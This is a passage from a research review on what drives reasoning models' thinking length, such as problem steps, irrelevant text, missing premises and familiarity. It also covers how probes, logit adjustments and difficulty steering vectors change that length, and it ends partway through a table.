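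The team varied both properties in ten tasks. In one task, which involves tracking shuffled objects, each swap adds a step to the run, and more objects mean more states. The models answered without instructions about length. The team then grouped the responses by length and found the length at which accuracy peaked, which it calls the critical length. Across 11 models, critical length had an average correlation of about 0.8 with run length but only 0.23 with the number of states.

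Individual models varied widely around the second average, from −0.88 to 0.84. For the six reasoning models alone, the averages are 0.75 for run length and 0.04 for the number of states, or 0.23 for states without the most extreme model. Run length is clearly the better predictor, but the number of states may still matter in some models. The relationship is regular enough to be useful. When the team predicted the critical length of new problems from $N$ and $k$ and discarded responses far from it, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 94.3 to 97.0 percent.

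The team looked for the most accurate length among the model's own uninstructed responses, so accuracy will tend to peak at a longer length on tasks that draw longer responses. The correlation is therefore evidence that models also write more when there are more steps, but it is indirect, because the most accurate length is not necessarily the length a model usually writes.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) measures thinking length directly. On tasks such as MAJORITY (deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros), GPT-5.2's thinking length grew in proportion to the size of the problem, and its accuracy stayed near perfect. On MAX (finding the largest number in a list) and EQUALITY (deciding whether two strings match), larger problems did not lead to more thinking. Models can also solve these two tasks almost perfectly with reasoning switched off. A longer problem therefore lengthens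 thinking only if it adds steps that the model needs to write out.

### Puzzles beyond a model's reach

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that thinking length does not always rise with the number of steps a problem needs. They gave five reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Thinking length rose with puzzle size at first, then fell near the size at which accuracy collapsed to zero, even though the models were mostly far below their token limits. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team took the fall as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning models.

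In one quick reply to the paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some outputs cut the list of moves short with a note that the full list would be too long. A full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which would take more than 300,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves instead, several models handled 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though in only a small number of trials. Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. A boat that holds three cannot take six or more pairs across.

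Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and replied that the remaining failures come too early for output limits to explain them. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 40. In River Crossing, accuracy mostly collapsed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. This reply defends the accuracy results well, but it doesn't explain why the models thought less.

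In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four without much extra thinking, although this can require about 200 moves. Token use peaked with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves are legal. A long solution that repeats a simple pattern evidently takes less thinking than a short one that the model has to search for. The run length of an automaton is a good guide to thinking length when the model must simulate every step, but not when it can find a shortcut.

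The replication also found that thinking sometimes stays long when a puzzle is too hard for the model. When the team asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, the model used fewer tokens per request once it began to fail, at around eight disks. But when two copies of the model worked on the puzzle in a dialogue, they kept writing at length while failing, often moving the same disks back and forth.

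Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret the fall in token use as an implicit recognition that the task is infeasible. If this recognition happened before thinking began, it would have to be an estimate of the chance of success, because an estimate of difficulty would keep rising with puzzle size. The fall could also come from a mistake that leads quickly to a wrong answer, or from the model abbreviating its solution partway through. We can't tell which explanation is right from total token counts alone.

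These experiments used models from the first half of 2025, and the sizes at which they failed are now mainly of historical interest. More recent results show little sign of a general fall. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each combine several cognitive abilities, reports that token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty, up to the hardest tasks. But its token counts include the prompt and are averaged over many models, so a decline in a single model near its own limit could go unnoticed.

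Models also differ in how much longer they think on harder problems. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive spatial puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots. The weaker models thought almost as long on easy puzzles as on hard ones, and models that thought more on average tended to do worse. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32 percent. A link between difficulty and thinking length in one model is therefore weak evidence for the same link in another.

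### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Thinking length might also follow difficulty only on the kinds of problem that appeared in training. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested this with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a maze. A* scores each cell by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left, and always explores the lowest-scoring cell next. The number of operations it performs measures exactly how much work a maze requires.

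The team trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm, each paired with a written record of the A* search and the resulting path. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80 percent of the time, and the length of its written search roughly matched the length of the actual A* search. On mazes from a different generator, this relationship disappeared. On 100 grids without walls, the model found only five valid paths, and on some grids it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without finding one.

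Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it requires. The experiment shows that a correlation found on familiar problems can disappear on unfamiliar ones. But the model had seen only one type of maze, and its failures on empty grids suggest that it had not learned a search procedure it could apply elsewhere. When a model cannot carry out the search, the length of its attempt is weak evidence of whether it adapts to difficulty. A fairer test would compare lengths only on the unfamiliar mazes that the model solves.

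Empty grids are also not always easy for A*. The team's version estimates the remaining distance as the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. Without walls, this gives every cell in the rectangle between start and goal the same score, so the algorithm may explore many of them, depending on how it breaks ties.

Reasoning models have seen a much wider range of problems, and reinforcement learning rewards them for correct answers, so their thinking length may adapt better. Familiarity could still affect them. Shojaee and colleagues suggest it as one reason Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, which probably appears less often online. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) uses the maze results to question the practice of reading thinking length as effort, including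 comparisons with human effort on the same problems.

### Human difficulty in GPT-OSS-20B

Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how many tokens GPT-OSS-20B wrote on AMC problems. Output length rose with the problems' difficulty for humans at all three effort settings, and the correlation was strongest at high effort. The model wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when they were well within its ability. The team concludes that thinking length reflects difficulty for humans more than the model's own risk of failure.

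The data support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Output length also rose as the model's success rate fell, so it correlated with both kinds of difficulty. Many success rates at high effort are at or near 100 percent, which weakens any correlation with them and so tilts the comparison in favour of human difficulty. With only five attempts per problem, the model has a 33 percent chance ($0.8^5$) of getting every attempt right on a problem it solves 80 percent of the time, so some problems that seem within its competence may not be.

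Problems that are harder for students also tend to need more steps, so GPT-OSS-20B could write more on them because there is more to work out, even if it has no representation of what students find difficult. Testing whether solution length or student difficulty explains the extra writing would require problems with solutions of similar length but very different student scores.

An older benchmark shows a weaker link between thinking length and difficulty for humans. *ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that in contest programming, reasoning models wrote about 60 percent more on medium problems than on easy ones, but only 15 percent more on hard problems than on medium ones. The better of the two models, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved under 3 percent of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Its output therefore levelled off where it had almost stopped succeeding, much as in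 the puzzle experiments.

### Irrelevant text

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that thinking length depends on more than the problem. It tested five models on the same problems in four settings: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, and together with a second problem in the same prompt. The table shows the average thinking length on 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

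| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After an earlier problem | Two at once, per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 (−43%) | 17,404 (−40%) | 20,165 (−30%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 (−32%) | 7,530 (−19%) | 5,635 (−39%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 (−51%) | 19,831 (−18%) | 17,408 (−28%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 (−14%) | 21,693 (−6%) | 13,653 (−41%) |
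| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 (−21%) | 30,421 (+3%) | 19,630 (−34%) |

Thinking got shorter in every case but one, and the effect grew with the amount of irrelevant text. On the easier MATH500 problems, adding a few hundred tokens of it cut Qwen3.5-27B's thinking by 18 percent, and longer insertions cut it by about 50 percent. The content of the text seems to matter little. With mathematical lemmas and their proofs in place of Shakespeare, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 15,465 tokens on the Olympiad problems, slightly fewer than with the plays.

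The last column bears on a proposal in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) that an efficient model's thinking should be proportional to a problem's complexity. One test of this is whether thinking is additive. If $C(x)$ is the amount of thinking on problem $x$, two independent problems in one prompt should satisfy

$$C(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \approx C(x_1) + C(x_2).$$

Qwen3.5-27B would need about 57,500 tokens for an average pair under this rule, but it used about 40,300. All five models used 28 to 41 percent fewer tokens than the rule requires. Their accuracy also fell, so greater efficiency alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

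When irrelevant text in the prompt shortens a model's thinking, most of the reduction is in checking. With such text, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer on MATH500 after 698 tokens instead of 797, 12 percent fewer, but its thinking after that point shrank by 36 percent. To test whether the prompt directly affects when the model stops, the researchers took nearly finished chains of thought, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model write 64 new ones after different prompts. The model ended its thinking in 21 percent of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, 26 percent with 128 irrelevant tokens and 46 percent with 16,000. Since the preceding thinking was the same each time, the irrelevant text must affect the choice to stop directly, and not only by changing the reasoning that leads up to it.

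This result counts against the idea that a problem's difficulty alone determines thinking length, because the problem never changed. The extra text may lower the model's internal estimate of difficulty or affect stopping in some other way. One clue is that the extra text raised the model's stated confidence. When Qwen3-32B rated partial solutions it had written without distractions, it gave 62 percent of them the top rating, compared with 90 percent after 16,000 irrelevant tokens. Applying a difficulty probe to the same problem with and without the extra text would show whether the model's encoding of difficulty also changes.

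Long prompts don't have to shorten a model's thinking. Irrelevant text reduced the thinking of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from 2,671 to 1,908 tokens. After Rodionov and colleagues trained it further on examples that included irrelevant text, it averaged 2,869 tokens without such text and 2,806 with it. This suggests that the original model thought less because such prompts were unfamiliar. That explanation fits the maze results better than a fixed link between difficulty and length does. The retrained model's accuracy still fell from 96.1 to 93.8 percent when irrelevant text was present, so restoring the length did not fully restore the quality of the reasoning.

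### Missing facts and stated difficulty

Removing text from a problem can make a model think longer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems, leaving the problems without a definite answer. The table compares response lengths for the original and altered problems, and shows the share of altered problems on which the model pointed out the gap instead of answering.

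| Model | Original | Premise missing | Ratio | Gap pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o (conventional) | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |

The altered problems are shorter and contain fewer numbers, so neither prompt length nor the amount of arithmetic can explain the increase. An early difficulty estimate could explain it if the model encodes an incomplete problem as a hard one. But the chains of thought suggest that the models may have continued because nothing they wrote settled the question, regardless of what they had encoded at the start. The models often mentioned the missing fact early, then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

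A more direct way to manipulate an estimate of difficulty is to tell the model how hard the problem is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think How to Think*, started the responses of R1-Distill models with either "This is a simple question, let's think quickly" or "It seems difficult, let's think thoroughly". These openings reduced length more than a reminder in the prompt to think quickly if the problem is easy. But each opening also tells the model how to think, so the effect may have come from that instruction rather than the difficulty label. The reduction was greatest when the label matched the problem's real difficulty. If the models were simply following the label, telling them that a hard problem was hard should have made them write more. An opening that stated only the difficulty would be a better test.

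Explicit requests for more thinking have only a small effect. Rodionov and colleagues found that a prompt demanding the absolute maximum reasoning effort lengthened thinking by about 15 percent in Gemma 4 31B and 14 percent in gpt-oss-120b, and made no difference to Qwen3.5-27B. Gpt-oss-120b was already running at its highest effort setting, which may have left little room for an increase. A trivial change to the prompt can have a larger effect. *Learning When to Think* (2025) reports that adding an ellipsis to the prompt made an R1-Distill model skip thinking altogether on some MATH500 problems, about equally often on those it usually solved and those it usually missed.

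### Drivers and correlates

The best-supported drivers of thinking length are those that researchers have varied in experiments: the number of steps a model must work through, a missing premise, and other text or problems in the prompt. How hard people find a problem and how often the model solves it are so far only known to correlate with thinking length, because problems that differ in difficulty also differ in how much work they require. The evidence for familiarity falls between these two groups. Familiarity clearly matters in a small network trained on mazes, and the Olmo experiment suggests that it matters in reasoning models too.

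None of the proven drivers of thinking length requires the model to estimate difficulty at the end of the prompt. A model that stopped when it had finished would also write more when there were more steps or when no answer fitted the question. Irrelevant text doesn't require an early estimate to have its effect, since the effect is still visible in the last 64 tokens of thinking.

To show that apparent difficulty itself affects thinking length, an experiment would have to change it while keeping the required steps the same. For example, a researcher could reword a routine calculation in the style of an Olympiad problem. If a difficulty probe rated the new version as harder and the model thought longer about it, extra solution steps could not explain the longer thinking. The effort of decoding unfamiliar wording still could explain it, so the experiment would also need a third version, with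 wording that is equally unusual but doesn't suggest a contest.

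## From an early estimate to the decision to stop thinking

An early estimate of difficulty can affect how long a reasoning model thinks only by influencing which tokens it generates later, because the model has no counter that it could set at the end of the prompt, for example to 3,000 tokens, and then count down.

The estimate remains available because attention heads can copy information from the last tokens of the prompt each time the model writes a new token. That information could lower the logit of the end-of-thinking token, or raise the logits of words such as "Wait", which start another check and delay the next natural stopping point. Rodionov's team found, using irrelevant text, that the prompt can affect stopping even when the chain of thought is nearly finished.

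### Small changes in the chance of stopping

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chain of thought consists of short steps, and that the end-of-thinking token has a 1 percent chance at the end of each step. The expected number of steps is $1/0.01 = 100$. Lowering the token's logit by 0.7, with all other logits unchanged, multiplies its odds by $e^{-0.7} \approx 0.5$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 0.5 \approx 0.005.$$

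The chance falls to about 0.5 percent, and the expected number of steps doubles to about 200.

The shift has this effect only if it applies at every step. If it applied only to the first step, the expected number of steps would rise from 100 to 100.5. An early estimate must therefore either influence the model repeatedly or change the text in a lasting way.

Words that open a check can have just as large an effect. If a model has an 80 percent chance of starting another check each time it reaches an answer, it will make four extra checks on average. At 90 percent, it will make nine. Going from 80 to 90 percent takes an increase of only about 0.8 in the logit.

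Real models don't have a constant chance of stopping. *SyncThink* (2026) tracks how the end-of-thinking token ranks among possible next tokens. While the model is still reasoning, the token moves between roughly 100th and 1,000th place, and it climbs steadily to first once the model reaches its conclusion. A token in 500th place usually has almost no chance of being chosen, so halving that chance changes very little. A shift of 0.7 would matter mainly at points where the model might stop, such as just after it has found an answer. This fits the finding that irrelevant text shortens checking much more than it shortens the search for a first answer.

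### An early token with a lasting effect

The clearest evidence that something early can keep influencing length through attention comes from experiments on the first token of the thinking block. R1-Distill models usually begin with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and they think much longer after "Okay" or "Alright" than after the other two. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, took chains of thought that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only that word, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. The table shows how many thinking tokens followed on GSM8K.

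| Model | Original opening | Replaced with "To" | Replaced with "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. The edited text reads oddly, which might shorten thinking, but the reverse replacement made thinking longer. The opening word evidently affects length in some way other than through the text immediately after it.

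The team then looked for the positions where this influence acts. At each position, they compared the model's next-token probabilities after "First" and after "Okay", with the text in between held fixed. A tenth of the positions accounted for 69 to 82 percent of the total difference. Blocking attention from the most sensitive positions to the first token shrank the gap in thinking length between the two openings by 51 to 96 percent. Blocking it from every third position shrank the gap less, even though this altered more positions.

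The probabilities of the first thinking token come directly from the activation at the last prompt token, so an early difficulty estimate could affect the length of thinking through the choice of that first token. If a harder problem made "Okay" more likely than "First", attention to that word could lengthen the rest of the thinking without the model using the estimate again. Liu and colleagues did not test whether difficulty affects the choice of opening word. They also blocked attention only to the opening word, so it remains unknown whether the prompt activations have a similar lasting influence of their own.

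### What steering does to the logits

Sheng and colleagues looked for the link between difficulty and stopping by adding their pre-allocation vector and recording the logits. Steering towards "hard" lowered the logit of the end-of-thinking token, and steering towards "easy" raised it. On R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, this logit changed far more than the logits of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole response. These changes are in the right direction to explain why steering towards "hard" lengthens thinking.

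The results show that the direction separating hard from easy problems also influences whether the model stops thinking, if that direction is present when the model decides. They do not show that information travels from the prompt to the later tokens, because the team added the vector at the thinking tokens too.

The evidence on reflection words is much weaker. Steering towards "hard" slightly raised the reported values for "Alright", "Hmm", "Oh" and "Wait". At the strongest setting, the increase was 0.006 for "Alright" and 0.00000009 for "Wait". If these are changes in logits, as the paper labels them, the odds of "Wait" rose by less than one part in ten million, which is too little to noticeably lengthen the model's reasoning.

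The numbers look more like changes in probability at the start of thinking, where "Alright" is common and "Wait" is rare. Steering towards "easy" lowered the value for "Alright" by 0.20. If that is a drop of 20 percentage points in the chance of opening with "Alright", the steering effect could come partly from replacing an opening that leads to long thinking with one that leads to short thinking.

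### Scaling the end-of-thinking logit

If steering works by changing the end-of-thinking logit, changing that logit directly might have the same effect. Sheng's team tested this on MATH500 by multiplying the logit by 2 or 0.8.

| Model | Thinking tokens, unscaled | Factor 2 | Factor 0.8 | Accuracy, unscaled | Factor 2 | Factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,317 | 4,446 | 16,159 | 82.8% | 82.0% | 0.15% |
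| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,393 | 1,013 | 11,309 | 92.2% | 56.2% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3,149 | 3,267 | 15,914 | 93.4% | 94.4% | 0.15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3,029 | 3,038 | 6,963 | 94.1% | 95.1% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 3,690 | 3,624 | 16,256 | 95.9% | 95.5% | 0% |

Doubling the logit made a large difference only on the 7B model. Its thinking shrank by 70 percent, but its answers grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens, so the whole response became 80 percent longer. With a factor of 0.8, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, and answers were only one or two tokens long.

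Sheng and colleagues conclude that changes in the end-of-thinking logit are "the result of planning, rather than the cause of planning". Even if these changes result from an earlier estimate, they can still be the immediate cause of stopping.

Multiplication is also a poor way to imitate steering. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the size of a single logit has no meaning on its own, yet the effect of multiplying a logit depends on its size. Suppose that at a natural stopping point the end-of-thinking token has a logit of 20 and the next most likely token has 18. Multiplying the 20 by 0.8 lowers it to 16, which makes the other token more likely. If every logit were 100 higher, the model would behave identically before scaling, but the same factor would subtract 24 instead of 4.

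This probably explains much of the table. A factor of 0.8 subtracts most where the logit is highest, which is often where the model is ready to stop. With that factor, three of the models kept thinking almost to the limit of 16,384 tokens. A factor of 2 adds most at the same points, where the token would usually have been chosen anyway, and it makes a negative logit even lower. That would leave thinking length nearly unchanged, as it was in four of the five models.

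Adding a constant works much better. *ThinkBrake*, a method by Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), ends thinking at a sentence boundary when

$$\ln \frac{p(\text{most likely other token})}{p(\text{end-of-thinking token})} \le \tau.$$

For a model that always picks its most likely token, this is equivalent to adding a small constant to the end-of-thinking logit at these boundaries. With $\tau = 0.1$, thinking stops when the end-of-thinking token is at least 90 percent as likely as the leading alternative. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that factor 2 had disrupted, this cut thinking on MATH500 by 23 percent and lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.0 percent. The loss was larger for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76.2 to 62.8 percent.

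The size of the addition can also depend on difficulty. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of its method that changes only the end-of-thinking logit, raising it more when a probe rates the remaining work as easier. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the average response on GSM8K fell from 1,494 to 414 tokens, while accuracy fell from 95 to 94 percent. On AIME 2024, the average fell only from 21,493 to 19,481 tokens, and accuracy did not change. Adding to this one logit can therefore make thinking length depend more strongly on difficulty without the breakdown that scaling caused, so the failed scaling test is not good evidence against a causal role for the logit.

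Besides changing this logit, steering alters activations throughout the model and therefore the content of the reasoning. The model could then reach a natural stopping point earlier or later. A test that changes only the logit cannot reproduce that part of the effect.

### Revising the estimate during thinking

An estimate made at the end of the prompt soon becomes outdated, because the problem may turn out to have a shortcut or the first approach may fail. The activations also change as the text grows. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much is Left?* that the remaining output length can be read linearly from the activations during generation. Two methods use such estimates to control thinking.

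*DyCon* divides the chain of thought into steps at each blank line. Tu and colleagues ran each model on 600 MATH problems and recorded the activation at the end of every step, along with the number of thinking tokens still to come, $r_s$. They define the difficulty of a step as

$$d_s = \frac{\ln(1+r_s) - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are those of $\ln(1+r_s)$ in the data. The logarithm prevents a few very long chains from dominating the fit. A ridge regression then learns to predict $d_s$ from the activation.

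While the model runs, the method uses each new prediction $\hat{d}_s$ to lower the logits of reflection words such as "Wait". If a word's logit is $m$ above the average for the whole vocabulary, the method subtracts

$$\delta = (1-\hat{d}_s) \times \begin{cases} m & \text{if } \hat{d}_s < \tau \\ \sqrt{m} & \text{if } \hat{d}_s \ge \tau, \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is now a difficulty threshold, the same for every model and task. It leaves words with below-average logits alone.

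Suppose the logit for "Wait" is 16 above average. On an easy step with $\hat{d}_s = 0.3$, below the threshold, the method subtracts $0.7 \times 16 = 11.2$, which divides the word's odds by about 73,000. On a hard step with $\hat{d}_s = 0.8$, above the threshold, it subtracts only $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, which roughly halves the odds. The method therefore almost prevents reflection on easy steps but only mildly discourages it on hard ones.

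Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, *DyCon* reduced response length by 4 to 41 percent. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. Single runs on AIME are noisy, but the result also held over 30 runs. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average response shrank from 13,358 to 10,183 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 53.1 to 54.7 percent.

To test whether the difficulty estimate matters, the team replaced it with a constant. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 53.3 percent to 33.3 percent. But the constant version also wrote 29 percent fewer tokens, so it may have done worse because it suppressed reflection more strongly. A constant that produced the same average length would be a fairer comparison.

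*DyCon* uses "difficulty" to mean remaining length, which by definition falls with every token. Its decline during thinking is therefore not evidence that the problem seems easier to the model. The models' own ratings are better evidence. When asked to rate the remaining difficulty from 1 to 3 after each step of the hardest MATH500 problems, the models gave an average rating that fell as thinking progressed, with some reversals.

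The predictions are also less accurate where thinking is longest. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the average prediction was 13 percent too low on MATH500 and 26 percent too low on AIME 2025. These figures compare averages, so errors on individual problems may be larger.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, start from a token budget that the user chooses. For each possible next token, a small separate network reads the model's activations and predicts a range of remaining lengths. The method then applies Bayes' rule:

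$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{finish within budget}) \propto p(\text{token}) \times P(\text{finish within budget} \mid \text{token}).$$

The next table works through an invented choice at the start of a paragraph, which is the only place where the method intervenes.

| Next token | Original chance | Chance of finishing within budget | Product | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 60% | 20% | 0.12 | 32% |
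| "So" | 30% | 50% | 0.15 | 41% |
| End-of-thinking token | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 27% |

The tight budget makes stopping almost three times as likely and "Wait" about half as likely, with no separate rule for either. As the budget runs out, the chance of finishing after "Wait" falls further.

Li and colleagues compared this with budget forcing, which cuts off thinking at a fixed number of tokens. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of thinking tokens in brackets.

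| Model and benchmark | Full thinking | Budget Guidance | Budget forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 91.6% (2,598) | 88.2% (1,329) | 86.0% (1,547) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 72.6% (7,694) | 56.7% (2,873) | 40.0% (2,936) |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 96.2% (4,613) | 93.0% (2,062) | 90.2% (2,545) |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% (13,660) | 50.0% (3,981) | 43.3% (4,010) |

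Guidance works better than an abrupt cutoff at similar lengths, but it cannot make up for the reduced thinking on hard problems. With smaller budgets, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often, so the method changes how the model reasons as well as when it stops.

At the first thinking token, the network predicts longer thinking for harder problems on both MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, although the team trained it only on mathematics. It also predicts longer thinking when the prompt encourages detailed reasoning, so its predictions depend on more than difficulty.

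The model itself may not make this early prediction. Li and colleagues trained the network on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, even when it was to be used with Qwen3-8B. In that case, the network learned to estimate from Qwen3-8B's activations how much more R1 would write. In both methods, outside software then turns the estimate into a change in token probabilities. The methods' success shows only that the activations contain enough information to control thinking length usefully.

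## Changing thinking length by adding difficulty and effort directions

Researchers can also change thinking length by adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. In one test this cut the average thinking length by 95 percent, and in another the average almost tripled. What researchers can learn about difficulty from such a result depends on how they found the vector. A vector computed from hard and easy problems may contain much more than difficulty, and vectors unrelated to difficulty can change thinking length too.

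### What a hard-minus-easy vector contains

Suppose that a prompt activation holds an estimate of difficulty $b$ along one direction, $d$, and an intended amount of deliberation, or effort, $e$ along another, $u$:

$$h = \mu + b\,d + e\,u + \text{everything else}.$$

A user who asks for a quick answer lowers $e$ without making the problem easier. Without such a request, the model may set its effort by the difficulty, so that $e = kb$. If hard and easy problems differ in average difficulty by $\Delta b$, the difference between their mean activations is then

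$$\Delta b\,(d + k\,u),$$

plus whatever else differs between them, such as topic. Adding this vector raises the difficulty estimate and the effort together. If the model thinks longer, the effort component may have done all the work, even if no later computation ever uses the difficulty estimate.

To isolate effort, an experimenter can keep the problems the same and change only the request, from "answer quickly" to "think this through". The average difficulty is then the same under both requests and cancels in the subtraction, leaving $\Delta e\,u$ and any other effects of the wording.

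Confusing the two directions leads to wrong conclusions. If an effort direction shortens thinking without hurting accuracy, the model was writing more than it needed, but it did not necessarily overestimate the difficulty. The two directions could also have different side effects, since a model that judges a problem easy might choose a different method as well as write less.

### The pre-allocation vector

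Sheng and colleagues started from difficulty, using four difference-in-means vectors, one for each MATH level from 2 to 5. The vectors are nearly parallel. Their cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) is about 0.99 at the layer where they are most similar and above 0.9 elsewhere. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the level 5 vector is slightly less similar to the other three, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.94 at layer 31.

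Some of this agreement comes from the method, because all four vectors subtract the same level 1 mean. Even if the five means were unrelated random points, the cosines would be about 0.5. The vectors would also be nearly parallel if level 1 were unusual and the other levels were all alike, but then they would have similar lengths, and in fact they get longer with each level. If, for example, the level 5 vector is twice as long as the level 2 vector and has a cosine of 0.99 with it, then the step from level 2 to level 5 has a cosine of 0.96 with the step from level 1 to level 2. The average activation therefore moves roughly along a straight line as problems get harder, although topic, notation and planned effort may all change along the same line.

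Sheng's team also fed the vectors to its length probes, which gave positive predictions at most layers. The team considers this further evidence that the vectors control thinking length, but the result was almost certain in advance. For a linear probe with weights $w$,

$$w \cdot (\text{mean}_i - \text{mean}_1) = \text{average prediction at level } i - \text{average prediction at level } 1.$$

The models write more at higher levels, so any probe that is roughly right on average will give a positive number. The team's formula also adds the probe's constant offset, which should cancel when one prediction is subtracted from another. This offset alone could make the result positive.

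For steering, the team added a multiple $\lambda$ of the average vector at every layer and every token position. The largest multiple was only 0.2, but the additions accumulate because the residual stream carries each one forward to the next layer. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has 64 layers, so if the vector were the same at every layer and later layers didn't respond to the change, the additions would total $64 \times 0.2 = 12.8$ times the average gap between harder problems and the easiest ones. The true multiple is different because each layer has its own vector and later layers do respond. Even so, the total change may be far larger than any difference between real problems.

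On mathematics problems, steering towards "easy" shortened thinking and generally lowered accuracy, while the final answers stayed about the same length. Steering towards "hard" lengthened thinking, which fits its lowering of the end-of-thinking logit. Moderate steering in that direction brought small gains in accuracy:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.8% → 83.0% | 28.3% → 29.6% | 44.4% → 44.7% |
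| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.2% → 92.7% | 50.4% → 55.0% | 58.1% → 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.7% → 94.1% | 61.3% → 67.1% | 62.2% → 63.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.1% → 94.7% | 63.8% → 67.5% | 63.5% → 64.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 95.9% → 96.0% | 65.4% → 66.7% | 31.3% → 31.3% |

The larger gains are all on AIME, which has 30 problems. With eight attempts at each, the 14B model's improvement is 14 more correct answers out of 240, and the standard error of such a difference can be as high as 4 percentage points. The table shows no losses, but that is less impressive if the team picked the best of several steering strengths for each model. Accuracy stopped improving, and sometimes fell, when the team steered more strongly.

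One of the paper's sample responses suggests how steering can shorten thinking. The problem is to compute $1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + \cdots + 99 - 100$. Without steering, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B begins with "Okay", pairs the terms to get −50, and then finds the same answer by other methods, using 2,253 tokens in total. With steering, it begins with "First", pairs the terms, and stops after a few sentences. R1-Distill models generally think less after "First" than after "Okay", so the change of opening word may explain part of the reduction. It can't explain all of it, because a steered response from QwQ-32B is also much shorter even though it still opens with "Okay".

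### The same vector on science questions and code

Sheng and colleagues computed their vector from mathematics problems but also tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average number of thinking tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
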